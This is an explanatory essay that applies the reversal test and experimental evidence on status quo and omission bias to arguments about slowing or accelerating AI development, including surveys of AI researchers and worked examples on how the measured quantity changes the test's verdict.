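# The reversal test, status quo bias and the choice of baseline in judging AI slowdowns

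## What the reversal test is and what counts as slowing AI

The reversal test is a way of checking whether an objection to a change rests on a bias towards the status quo. Suppose a person says that slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would be bad because it would delay new medicines and economic growth. The test is to ask whether speeding it up would be good. If the person says yes, the two opinions are consistent, and the discussion can move on to the evidence for them. If the person says no, they are claiming that the current speed of AI development is better than any speed close to it. That may be true, but it is a more surprising claim than either opinion alone, so the person should give a reason for it.

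Here, "pace" means the rate at which the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems increase. Whether anyone should lower it became a pressing question in 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed pacing frontier AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) discusses his proposal. The reversal test is twenty years older and comes from a dispute about a different subject.

### The test and its rationale

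In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) suspected that much of the opposition to human enhancement came from status quo bias, which they defined as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". This definition makes the bias an error, so someone who prefers the present state of affairs because it really is better does not have it.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015) defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo. Error is not part of this definition, so whether a given case is irrational is a separate question, and Nebel thinks some cases are not. He suggests that a rough sign of the bias is that the preference would go away if the person learned that the preferred outcome was not the status quo. Nebel's wider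 definition is more useful for AI because it lets us ask whether somebody is partial to today's pace before asking whether the partiality is a mistake.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe and affordable technology, such as a form of genetic engineering, that makes people more intelligent. Many critics expected its consequences to be bad on balance because people might get bored more quickly or invent worse weapons, and inequality might deepen if only some could have the treatment. Defenders attributed these worries to a bias against the new, but the critics could reply that the defenders were biased in favour of it. To get past this exchange, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to lower human intelligence by an equally safe method. They expect nearly all the critics to say no. Those critics would then hold that the present level, which nobody chose, is better for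 society than a slightly higher or slightly lower one.

The general test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad overall consequences. They then consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad overall, "the onus is on those who reach these conclusions to explain" why no change in the quantity could improve matters. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

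Applied to the pace of AI, the reasoning behind the test has five steps:

1. Slowing AI a little would make things worse overall.
2. Speeding AI up a little would make things worse overall.
3. So the present pace is better than the paces just above and just below it.
4. Of all the paces that AI could have, only a few are better than their neighbours on both sides.
5. So, unless there is some special reason, it is unlikely that the present pace is one of those few.

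A value of the kind described in step 3 is a local optimum, which means that any small move away from it, up or down, makes things worse. Such values are rare. Let V(p) be the overall goodness of the consequences when AI develops at pace p, and suppose that V is a smooth curve. A small increase in p improves things where the curve rises, and a small decrease improves them where it falls. Both changes can make things worse only where the slope is zero, and even there they may not, since the point may be the bottom of a dip, where both changes help. The curve may have one peak or several over a wide range of paces, but almost every point on it lies on a slope.

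Step 3 follows strictly from steps 1 and 2, but step 5 is a judgement of likelihood, so the test only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord say that people can often meet the challenge. For instance, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably at a local optimum, because natural selection would have eliminated worse ratios. Pointing to a process like this, which pushes the quantity towards its best value, is enough to answer the challenge.

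Someone who has rejected both a slower and a faster pace, and who can give no reason why the present one should be best, has probably made a mistake in step 1 or step 2. The test does not show which of the two judgements is wrong, so it favours neither acceleration nor slowing until the person decides which judgement to give up.

A person who cannot explain a preference is also not necessarily biased. Bostrom and Ord partly address this by citing psychological experiments that suggest a widespread attachment to the status quo, which give some reason to suspect bias before the test begins. Nebel thinks that failing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for status quo bias, and that the test is a good but fallible guide to the irrational kind. Steve Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test's wording needs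 modifying and that Bostrom and Ord did not make the burden of proof clear enough. He also thinks that they missed a way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they supposed.

A person can easily pass the test by accepting one of the two changes. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposed genetic enhancement because he valued an openness to what parents do not choose in their children. He would apparently agree that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, and Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass. Their contrasting example is the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American president. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council raised doubts about much longer lives and asked whether lives at the time were already too long. It denied wishing them shorter but did not explain why. It also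 denied that the average at the time was ideal, which makes an explanation harder to supply.

### What the test covers

The test needs a quantity that can go up or down by degrees. The topic page on it at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that any decision about a departure from the status quo along such a scale will do, whether or not it belongs to applied ethics. The pace of AI qualifies. The same page warns against confusing the test with a neighbouring device, in which one imagines that the proposed change has already happened and asks whether one would undo it. A person who is wondering about a move to another city might imagine living there already and ask whether to move back. That exchanges the status quo and the alternative, but it compares the same two options throughout. The reversal test brings in a third option on the far side of the status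 quo. (Bostrom and Ord also have a two-stage version, the double reversal test, for cases in which an outside factor shifts the quantity first.)

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. It would be an odd coincidence if the best pace lay within one per cent of today's, but much less odd if it lay somewhere between half and double today's pace, which is all that someone who rejects both halving and doubling has claimed. That person can consistently think that a slightly slower or faster pace would be better. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who rejects every modest adjustment than to someone who rejects only a complete stop and a drastic acceleration.

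The reversal test applies only to claims about overall consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are deontological constraints, which are moral limits on what one may do even for the sake of a better result. Suppose someone opposes a slowdown because they think governments have no right to forbid peaceful research. They have made no claim about which pace would turn out best, so asking whether speeding up would be better does not address their objection. If they add that the ban would leave everybody poorer, the test applies to that claim.

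### Three ways to slow AI

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development below what it would otherwise have been. People who argue about slowdowns often have different measures in mind. Katja Grace distinguishes three in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts.

One is less AI progress in general. Grace's example is a fall in general funding for AI, though under the definition just given, someone would have to intend the fall. A legal cap on speed would also count. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how regulators might restrain firms that take too much risk, defends such caps by arguing that restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous to develop further.

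Slowing AI can also mean shifting effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes. If widespread concern about very large AI models drove researchers and funders to other projects, the total amount of research might stay the same. Whether AI progress slowed would depend on how much the abandoned work had been adding to the capabilities of the most advanced systems.

The remaining measure is a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Grace adds that this might mean a permanent end for systems that are unsafe by nature. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" includes a similar condition, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*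 (2025) proposes holding back AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues for cautious limits because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. From here on, "pause" means a slowdown that stops a defined kind of AI development for a time, with or without a safety condition for ending it.

Some of these measures have clearer opposites than others. The opposite of less progress in general is more progress in general, and the opposite of moving effort away from risky work is moving effort towards it. A halt has a less obvious opposite. Its length can vary, and under the proposed international agreement, world leaders are to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. But someone who wants no pause is already at the end of that scale, since a pause can't be shorter than zero. The reversed question for this person has to be whether the pace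 of progress should be higher, or whether developers should have to produce less evidence of safety than they do now.

### Doing, allowing and the baseline

Some objections to a pause are about harm more than about the best speed, and they depend on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A neighbour looking after someone's houseplants can kill them with weedkiller or let them die by not watering them. The neighbour could have prevented the loss in both cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* treats this as what doing and allowing harm have in common. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's account, which the entry sets out, people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going, and allow harm when they remove an obstacle to such a sequence or fail to stop it. Many moral views hold that doing harm is harder to justify than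 allowing it, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, disagree.

Calling something a harm or a loss normally involves comparing it with something else, which Daniel Immerman calls the baseline in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. When a shop charges more for card payments than for cash, the difference is a discount for cash customers if the baseline is the card price, and a surcharge for card customers if it is the cash price. Bostrom and Ord recall that credit card companies lobbied hard for the word "discount", though every customer would have paid the same under either name. Three baselines are in use for judging a slowdown of AI.

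The most familiar baseline is the current pace of AI progress. On this baseline, people lose something when AI progresses more slowly than it does now. This resembles what philosophers call the temporal account of harm. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh states it as the view that a person suffers a harm if and only if that person is worse off than before. The resemblance is only partial because the current pace is a speed, not a level of well-being, so people's lives can keep improving while the pace falls.

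A no-development baseline compares outcomes with a world in which nobody builds more advanced AI. Any good the new systems do then counts as a gain, however late it comes, and any damage they do counts as a loss. Immerman's own account of harm is partly similar. He holds that an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them, and for a company that builds AI, doing nothing would include not building it.

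The counterfactual trajectory is the course that AI development would have taken without the act in question. The counterfactual account of harm uses the same kind of baseline. As Unruh states it, an event harms people when it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Immerman describes a patient with a steadily worsening disease whose doctor gives a treatment that slows the decline. The patient is worse off than last month but better off than after a month without treatment. The definition of a slowdown given above already relies on this baseline. If AI would have moved twice as fast next year, a rule that kept it at this year's pace would be a slowdown, even though the pace would not have changed.

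## Evidence of status quo bias in experiments and in surveys on AI's speed

The reversal test's burden of proof is fair only if people often prefer an option because it is the status quo. Economists and psychologists have run many experiments to test this. In the usual design, two groups choose among the same options, but the researchers tell one group that a particular option is already in place. If more people in that group choose it, being told it was the status quo influenced them.

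Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students in economics classes. In one question, some students imagined that they had inherited a large sum of money from a great-uncle and had to choose among four investments: shares in a moderate-risk company, which had a 50% chance of rising 30% in a year and a 30% chance of falling 20%; shares in a riskier company; treasury bills with a nearly certain return of 9%; or municipal bonds that paid 6% tax-free. Others read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Each of the four was the existing investment in some version of the question, and no student saw more than one version.

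Students were much more likely to choose an investment when it was the existing one. To show the typical size of the effect across their questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser imagine an election between two candidates who would split the vote evenly if neither held office. If voters behaved like the students, an incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent's share would rise from 25% to 38.5%. The effect was weaker when people had a strong preference among the options, so it would probably matter more for people who are undecided about AI's pace than for those with firm views.

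Bostrom and Ord cite a survey that asked Californian electricity customers for their preference among six combinations of reliability and price. One group of customers had much more reliable power than the other. In that group, 60.2% preferred their own service and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with less reliable power, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one. If the two groups had similar needs, these answers are hard to explain without some attachment to the status quo. But the researchers had not assigned customers to their service at random. People who have frequent power cuts may have bought generators or changed their habits, which would make better service worth less to them.

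Bostrom and Ord also accept that some attachment to the status quo is not a mistake. In another experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap, and about 90% kept what they had. They may have grown fond of their gifts. That defence is weaker for someone who says that the present pace of AI is best for humanity, because this is a judgement about everyone's interests rather than the speaker's own preferences.

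### Which effects held up

In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They found status quo bias again for three of the four questions.

Status quo bias was most consistent in a question about public policy, where participants divided a highway commission's budget between research on safer cars and research on safer roads. The odds of choosing a given division were at least 2.47 times as high when it was the current one as when it was an alternative to the current one. Of the four questions, this is the closest to one about AI's pace, because it asks for a policy on a sliding scale. The investment question gave weaker results. Participants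 were more likely to choose each of the four investments when it was the status quo, but for the two company shares the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The effect mostly did not appear when people chose the colour of a wagon they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing the colour costs nothing and has a certain result, whereas someone thinking about changing jobs may worry about moving house or disliking the new workplace, even if the question mentions neither. If they are right, we would expect people to cling to the status quo on the pace of AI, because changing it would have large and uncertain effects. But uncertainty can also be a good reason to leave something alone, so it would be harder to show that clinging to the status quo was a mistake.

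### Preferring the status quo and preferring to do nothing

In most of these experiments, people keep the status quo by doing nothing. Someone who leaves the great-uncle's portfolio alone may be attached to it, or may just be reluctant to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would not vaccinate a child against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000, even when the vaccine would kill only 5 in 10,000.

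Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated status quo bias from omission bias by describing situations in which the status quo would change unless somebody acted. In their first experiment, 20 students read about people who had lost money on shares. In one story, Frank and Henry were each asked by an investment manager whether they objected to switching to another company's shares. Frank did not object, so his shares were switched, while Henry acted to keep his old shares by objecting. Each would have been $1,200 better off if he had made the opposite choice. If change is what makes a bad result painful, Frank should feel worse, but over five such stories, 14 of the 20 students usually ranked the person in Henry's position as feeling worse. Only 4 usually ranked them the other way round.

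In the second experiment, fifty students chose between pairs of options, such as two sets of library rules, one allowing more books and the other a longer loan. Each student saw every pair in nine versions, which varied both the rules in force and the rules that would apply if the student did nothing. Ritov and Baron looked at the cases in which a student's choice differed between two versions. When the versions differed only in what would happen if the student did nothing, 72% of the reversals favoured doing nothing. When they differed only in which option was the status quo, 51% favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce.

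The third experiment set the two tendencies against each other. Twenty-five students first said which of two options they preferred, and later read that one option was in force and the other would replace it unless they objected. They failed to object 27% of the time when the option in force was the one they had preferred, but objected only 10% of the time when it was the one they had liked less.

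These samples are small, and Ritov and Baron conclude only that omission bias causes at least part of what others had called status quo bias. Some attachment to the status quo remained in the second experiment when both options required an action, with 62% of the reversals favouring it. In a follow-up, *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov again varied the two factors independently, and most of their experiments showed an overall bias towards omissions. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison and colleagues (2020) repeated an older experiment on omission bias with 313 people, who judged harm through action more immoral than harm through inaction. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. The replication supports the existence of omission bias, but it did not test whether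 omission bias explains attachment to the status quo.

The difference matters for AI because the pace may change without any government deciding to change it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research group METR concluded in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI models. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from publication, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If the pace is rising and will keep rising unless governments step in, someone attached to today's pace would want them to step in, while someone biased towards inaction would let the pace rise.

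When the pace is steady, the two people are much harder to tell apart. Both would reject a law to slow AI and a programme to speed it up, so the reversal test would challenge both, even though one cares about the pace and the other only dislikes intervention.

### What AI researchers say about speed

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. The survey took place in autumn 2023, and about 15% of those invited took part. One question was what speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would leave respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents were told to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally".

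| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the new survey, says that 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and the response rate was 10%. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

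In a newer and much smaller poll, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of them wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed. To apply the reversal test, we would also need to know how many of the others liked the present pace and how many wanted a faster one. All three surveys cover researchers, whose views may differ a good deal from the public's.

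Under the reversal test, only people who choose "current speed" have to explain why today's speed would be best. In 2023, nearly three quarters of respondents thought another speed would be better, and slightly more people chose "somewhat slower" than "current speed". By contrast, about 60% of the electricity customers preferred what they already had.

Choosing "current speed" does not prove bias. The survey offered only five answers, so someone who thinks the best pace is 5% below today's may well choose "current speed" without claiming that today's pace is better than every pace near it. Others may choose it because it is the middle answer and they don't know which pace is best. Under the question's wording, any change would affect all projects equally, so respondents could not reject a slowdown on the ground that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. They could still have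 had other reasons for preferring the current speed, but the survey did not ask for them.

It is also unclear what respondents who chose "current speed" meant by it. Most respondents told Grace and colleagues that progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, and the median time was only five years. Some may have taken "current speed" to mean the rate in 2023, and others a continuation of the trend, including its acceleration. If METR's estimate is right and holds beyond Anthropic, someone content with the speed of 2023 might think today's speed far too high. One therefore cannot count those who chose "current speed" as supporters of today's pace.

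Status quo bias could also have influenced people who chose another answer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that anchoring, the pull of a starting figure on later estimates, contributes to it, especially when the options lie on a continuous scale. Someone whose reasons support a much slower pace might start from the current pace, adjust down only a little and answer "somewhat slower". That person would pass the reversal test despite being biased.

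### A survey that could detect the bias

Nebel's sign of status quo bias is a preference that depends on the option's being the status quo. Researchers can check for it by giving different groups different information about the status quo and comparing their answers. Asking people whether they are biased does not work. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students afterwards, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they themselves would.

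AI researchers already know roughly how fast AI is moving, so the survey would have to describe an imaginary world. In this world, developers need a certain number of months to improve their best systems by a fixed amount. Everyone reads the same account of the benefits and dangers, then chooses the best pace from the same list: 6, 9, 12, 18 or 24 months per improvement. One randomly chosen group reads nothing about the current pace, a second reads that it is 9 months, and a third reads that it is 18.

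Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups should hold similar views before they read anything. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 25% of the first group choose 9 months, compared with 40% of the second and 18% of the third. Calling 9 months the current pace would then have raised its share by 15 percentage points compared with stating no current pace, and by 22 points compared with calling 18 months current. The comparison would show a bias in the group as a whole, but it could not identify which of the 40% would have chosen 9 months anyway.

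Some of the difference might have a sensible explanation. People may assume that a pace already in use has proved safe, or that changing it would be costly. To remove these reasons, researchers could tell the survey's respondents that a lottery had set the current pace and that changing it would cost nothing. They could also use Ritov and Baron's method by telling half of each group that the pace will change unless the government acts. If people favour the current pace only when it requires no action, the cause is reluctance to act.

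Such a survey need not be very large. Xiao and colleagues calculated that they needed 355 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably with five versions of each question. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers' answers depend heavily on wording. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers implied even odds of such machines in 34 years when the question gave future years and asked for probabilities, but in 17 years when it gave probabilities and asked for years. A label such as "current speed" might well affect these researchers too.

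### Bias towards the new

The opposite charge is that people who want faster AI have a progress bias, meaning they prefer an option because it is new or looks like progress. The reversal test cannot detect this bias because it only flags people who oppose both speeding AI up and slowing it down. Someone who wants faster AI mainly for the excitement of new technology would pass.

The experiments above offer little evidence of a general taste for novelty. In the second round of the replication by Xiao and colleagues, people chose the silver-blue wagon more often when it was an alternative than when it was already on order, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that people had preferred in blind tastings, customers wanted the old one back, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that it went on to outsell the new one by three to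 one.

But AI researchers, unlike the cola drinkers, have chosen to work on advancing AI. Some may have chosen the field because they already had good reasons to think progress in it would help people, and others may have come to value progress because they work on it. The near balance between "faster" and "slower" in the surveys does not show whether either bias is present, since a bias towards the new in some respondents could offset excessive caution in others.

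The split-sample survey could also help here if the researchers looked at more than the share of people choosing the current pace. Suppose that people who believe an improvement now comes every 18 months tend to choose 12 months, while those who believe it comes every 12 choose 9, and those who believe it comes every 9 choose 6. Each group wants AI to go one step faster than it believes AI is going now. Since they all read the same account of the benefits and dangers, their answers would reflect a wish for acceleration as such more than a view about which pace is best. If each group instead wanted AI to go one step slower, the same reasoning would count against the people who favour a slowdown.

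## Whether opposing a slowdown commits someone to acceleration

Someone who opposes slowing AI does not have to favour speeding it up, but some ways of opposing a slowdown come close to requiring it. Someone who thinks even a slight slowdown would make the world worse must think either that a slight acceleration would make it better or that today's pace is one of the rare speeds that are better than both slightly slower and slightly faster ones. Someone who objects only to a complete stop, or only to the government force a slowdown might involve, claims much less.

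No published work seems to apply the reversal test to the pace of AI. One difficulty is that people can measure this pace in several ways, and the result may depend on which they choose.

### Running the test on AI's pace

Before asking about both a slowdown and an acceleration, we have to choose which quantity would change, such as how quickly AI capabilities grow, how quickly developers increase the computing power they use, or the date when AI reaches a given capability. We also have to choose the size of the change, such as 10% or one year.

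People who say they don't know whether a slower pace would be better or worse have not claimed that today's pace is best, so they don't have to explain why it would be. They can still oppose a law to slow AI because they think a costly law needs better evidence. An executive can also call a slowdown unnecessary without claiming that it would do harm.

A "10% slowdown" can mean several things. *When AI builds itself* tracks progress at Anthropic by the length of the tasks its models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours, which is three doublings. With 10% fewer doublings, the later model would have managed tasks of about 9.7 hours. With 10% fewer hours gained, it would have managed about 11 hours. Two people who reject "a 10% slowdown" may therefore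 be rejecting different things.

### How the choice of quantity can change the answer

Suppose that at today's speed AI will reach some capability in five years. An economist believes the best time for it to arrive is three years from now, and that each year too early is as bad as each year too late. We first ask her about speed. Halving the speed would delay the capability until ten years from now, which she thinks is worse. Doubling it would bring the capability in two and a half years, only six months before her ideal date, so she favours doubling and passes the reversal test.

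Now we ask her about dates. A delay of five years would again mean waiting ten years, which she rejects. The opposite change would bring the capability five years sooner, which means today. She rejects that too, because today is three years from her ideal date and the expected date is only two. She now seems to be defending the status quo, though her opinions have not changed. The two questions gave different results because doubling the speed and subtracting five years are different changes.

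This problem goes away when the changes are small. Whether we ask her about one month later and one month sooner, or about 2% slower and 2% faster, she prefers the earlier arrival. This holds whenever one quantity determines the other, as speed determines the arrival date here. So someone who suspects that an answer depends on the choice of quantity can repeat the question with a smaller change.

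Computing power does not determine the pace in this way, because AI also improves when researchers find better methods. Suppose, with round numbers, that developers use four times as much computing power each year in their largest training runs, and that better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computing power by twelve each year. If governments froze computing power at its present level and methods kept improving at the same rate, a capability that was five years away would arrive in about eleven years. So the freeze would cut the pace by a little more than half. The real effect might be larger, since researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

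A person can therefore give different answers about computing power and about capabilities. They might oppose a limit on computing power because developers would turn to better methods, which regulators find harder to observe, and also oppose a programme to build more data centres. Since they reject a change in either direction, under the reversal test they owe an explanation, and their reason for opposing the limit is part of it. If we ask instead about the growth of capabilities, the same person may say that slower would be better, and they then pass the test without further explanation.

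Some people want dangerous AI systems to arrive later but don't want to slow down or speed up AI development this year. They think extra time is worth more once researchers have nearly dangerous models to study, and they fear that a slowdown now would make a later one harder. It would be unfair to accuse them of status quo bias just because they reject both changes to this year's pace, since they favor a change in the arrival date.

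### Small slowdowns and full stops

What an opponent of slowing AI has to believe depends heavily on the size of the change. Suppose there is a single best speed for AI, and things get steadily worse as the actual speed moves away from it, equally quickly in both directions. Suppose also that we know only that the best speed lies between zero and four times today's speed, with every value in that range equally likely.

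If today's speed is 1, a 10% cut would bring it to 0.9. The cut is worse than today's speed if the best speed is closer to 1 than to 0.9, that is, above 0.95. A 10% rise, to 1.1, is worse than today's speed if the best speed is below 1.05. Both changes are worse only if the best speed is between 0.95 and 1.05. That interval is 0.1 wide in a range of 4, so the probability is 2.5%.

For a full stop and a doubling, the midpoints are 0.5 and 1.5 times today's speed. Both changes are worse than today's speed if the best speed lies between those midpoints, which has a probability of 25%. A person who rejects both large changes is therefore ten times as likely to be right as one who rejects both small changes. This quantifies Bostrom and Ord's remark about very large changes.

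These numbers also measure how far rejecting a slowdown commits someone to acceleration. Suppose they are right that a slowdown of a certain size would make things worse. The table gives the probability that an acceleration of the same size would make things better, under two assumptions about where the best speed might lie.

| Size of the change | Best speed between 0 and 4 times today's | Best speed between 0 and 2 times today's |
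|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 85% | 60% |
| 100% (full stop or doubling) | 71% | 33% |

The choice of range hardly matters in the top row. Someone who is right to reject a 10% slowdown should almost always welcome a 10% acceleration, unless they know something special about today's pace. The choice matters a great deal in the bottom row. If the best speed is at most twice today's, most of the possible best speeds that would make a full stop worse than today's pace would also make a doubling worse. A range of zero to four tilts the comparison towards acceleration from the start, because today's speed is near its lower end.

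Someone who rejects a full stop may still want AI to go a little slower. With the narrower range, if a full stop would be worse than today's speed, there is a 30% chance that a 10% slowdown would be better. An argument that a pause would be a disaster is therefore not an argument against a modest slowdown. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often make a similar mistake by treating any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all.

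The example assumes that going too fast is exactly as bad as going too slowly. Many people would deny this, but the assumption matters less than it may seem. If things got worse twice as quickly above the best speed as below it, the probabilities that both changes are worse would still be 2.5% and 25%, because the interval of best speeds that makes both changes worse would move up but keep the same width. The assumption that every speed in the range is equally likely to be best matters more. Anyone with evidence that the best speed is close to today's can reasonably reject both small changes.

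### When one change brings others with it

The reversal test applies to one quantity at a time. One objection is that this treats a human being as a collection of settings, each of which is either at its best value or could be improved on its own. If the settings depend on each other, it makes little sense to ask whether one is too high or too low. On this view the test also offers a false choice, since a person can refuse enhancement without believing that human nature is perfect.

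The objection looks strong for AI because nobody can change the pace without changing other things. A fall in funding would reduce safety research as well as progress in capabilities. A limit in one country would change which country leads. It may not be possible to slow the dangerous systems while keeping the most useful ones, since AI agents that could do most kinds of scientific work would be useful and dangerous for the same reason. The survey question in which any change of speed affected all projects equally avoided these complications, but real policies can't.

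We can meet part of the objection by asking about a policy instead of the pace. Suppose that governments already limit the computing power that developers may use, and let x be the strictness of the limit. Changing x would alter the pace, the amount of safety research and the gap between rival companies all at once, but the overall goodness of the results would still depend on x. At most values of x, a small change in one direction would improve the results. Someone who opposes both a slightly stricter and a slightly looser limit therefore needs to give a reason. The answer would apply to this limit and might be different for another way of slowing AI.

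Where no limit exists, the parameter x is already at the end of its scale. If there is no pause, for example, its length is zero and can't be reduced. The status quo could then be best simply because every limit would do harm, which requires no unlikely coincidence. Reversing the question would require a wider scale, perhaps one that runs from strict limits through no policy to public subsidies.

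The objection also points to a good reason for rejecting both changes. If a table stands level on four legs, making one leg a centimetre longer or shorter will make it wobble. That leg's length is at a local optimum because it matches the others. Yet the whole table may be too low, in which case lengthening all four legs would improve it.

Suppose AI were advancing exactly as fast as regulators could learn to handle it. Faster AI would leave the regulators behind, and slower AI would delay benefits they were ready for. Both changes would then be bad, and a person who said so would not be showing status quo bias. But it wouldn't follow that the present arrangement is best, because faster AI with faster regulators might be better. Bostrom and Ord allow for combinations like this, such as selling an enhancement together with measures to reduce inequality, and suggest applying the reversal test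 to each pair of policies in turn.

This defence works for AI only if the pace of development does match something. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI is moving much faster than politics. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If he is right, the pace of AI is already out of balance with politics, so preserving that balance cannot be a reason to leave the pace alone.

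A related complaint is that the reversal test puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. On this view, people who want society to prepare for an uncertain technological future should have to produce evidence, just as people who want action on global warming have to show that the warming is real. It is fair to demand evidence from anyone who proposes a slowdown or an acceleration, and the reversal test doesn't change that. Under the test, only people who claim that both changes would make things worse have to explain why, and it would be odd if they didn't need evidence for either claim.

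### Objecting to the speed or to the means

Many people who oppose slowing AI object to what somebody would have to do to slow it, rather than to the slower pace itself. Grace collected reasons that people gave her for not trying to slow AI, and they include objections of both kinds.

Some reasons for opposing a slowdown concern the speed of AI development itself. Advanced AI might help prevent other catastrophes, so a delay would leave humanity exposed to them for longer. Safety research may be of little use until shortly before dangerous systems arrive, in which case a delay would gain little. Grace also suspects that some people fear dying just before AI makes much longer lives possible.

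Other reasons for opposing a slowdown concern how it would be carried out. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose arguments Grace summarises, worried that a campaign for slower AI would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, letting reckless developers reach advanced AI first. He also thought coordinating the whole world would be very hard. Others told Grace that regulators know too little about advanced AI to regulate it well.

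We can tell whether someone objects to slower AI progress itself or only to the means of slowing it by imagining a slowdown that nobody forced. Suppose AI research turns out to be harder than expected, and progress slows by 10% everywhere. Someone who would regret this objects to the slower speed, and we can then ask whether a 10% faster pace would be good. Someone who would be relieved objects only to the means. They already think slower would be better, so they pass the reversal test while opposing every slowdown a government is likely to attempt.

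We can also ask whether people who oppose a policy to speed up AI would object if the same speedup happened by chance. Some people oppose public subsidies for AI because they dislike giving taxpayers' money to large companies. They might be delighted if a lucky discovery sped up every developer by 10% at no cost to the public. Other opponents of subsidies would be alarmed by such a discovery because they object to the speed itself.

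Objections to the means can also be about consequences. Someone may fear that a government with the power to stop AI research would abuse it. The natural quantity to test is then how much control governments have over AI developers, and the reversed question is whether they should have less than they do now. Governments already have some control. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A critic of state power who would abolish such controls passes the test, but one who would keep them exactly as they are should explain why.

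A halt by one country alone is another case in which the means matter. The quantity being judged is that country's pace, and other countries can change theirs in response. Its government might reject a slower pace because rivals would overtake it, and a faster pace because rivals would speed up too. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar case in which only people of average welfare receive a treatment that changes their intelligence. Raising or lowering it would make society less equal, so being level with others is a local optimum for someone who values equality. A government that reasons this way about its own pace could still want the whole world to go faster or slower.

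Someone who objects to state coercion must also consider slowdowns that don't involve it. In Grace's examples, researchers stop advancing AI capabilities, funders move their money to other work, and companies publish less of what helps their competitors. She points out that early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised their own moratorium. Many countries also refrain, without any explicit agreement, from genetically manipulating humans, though she thinks the practice would make them more competitive.

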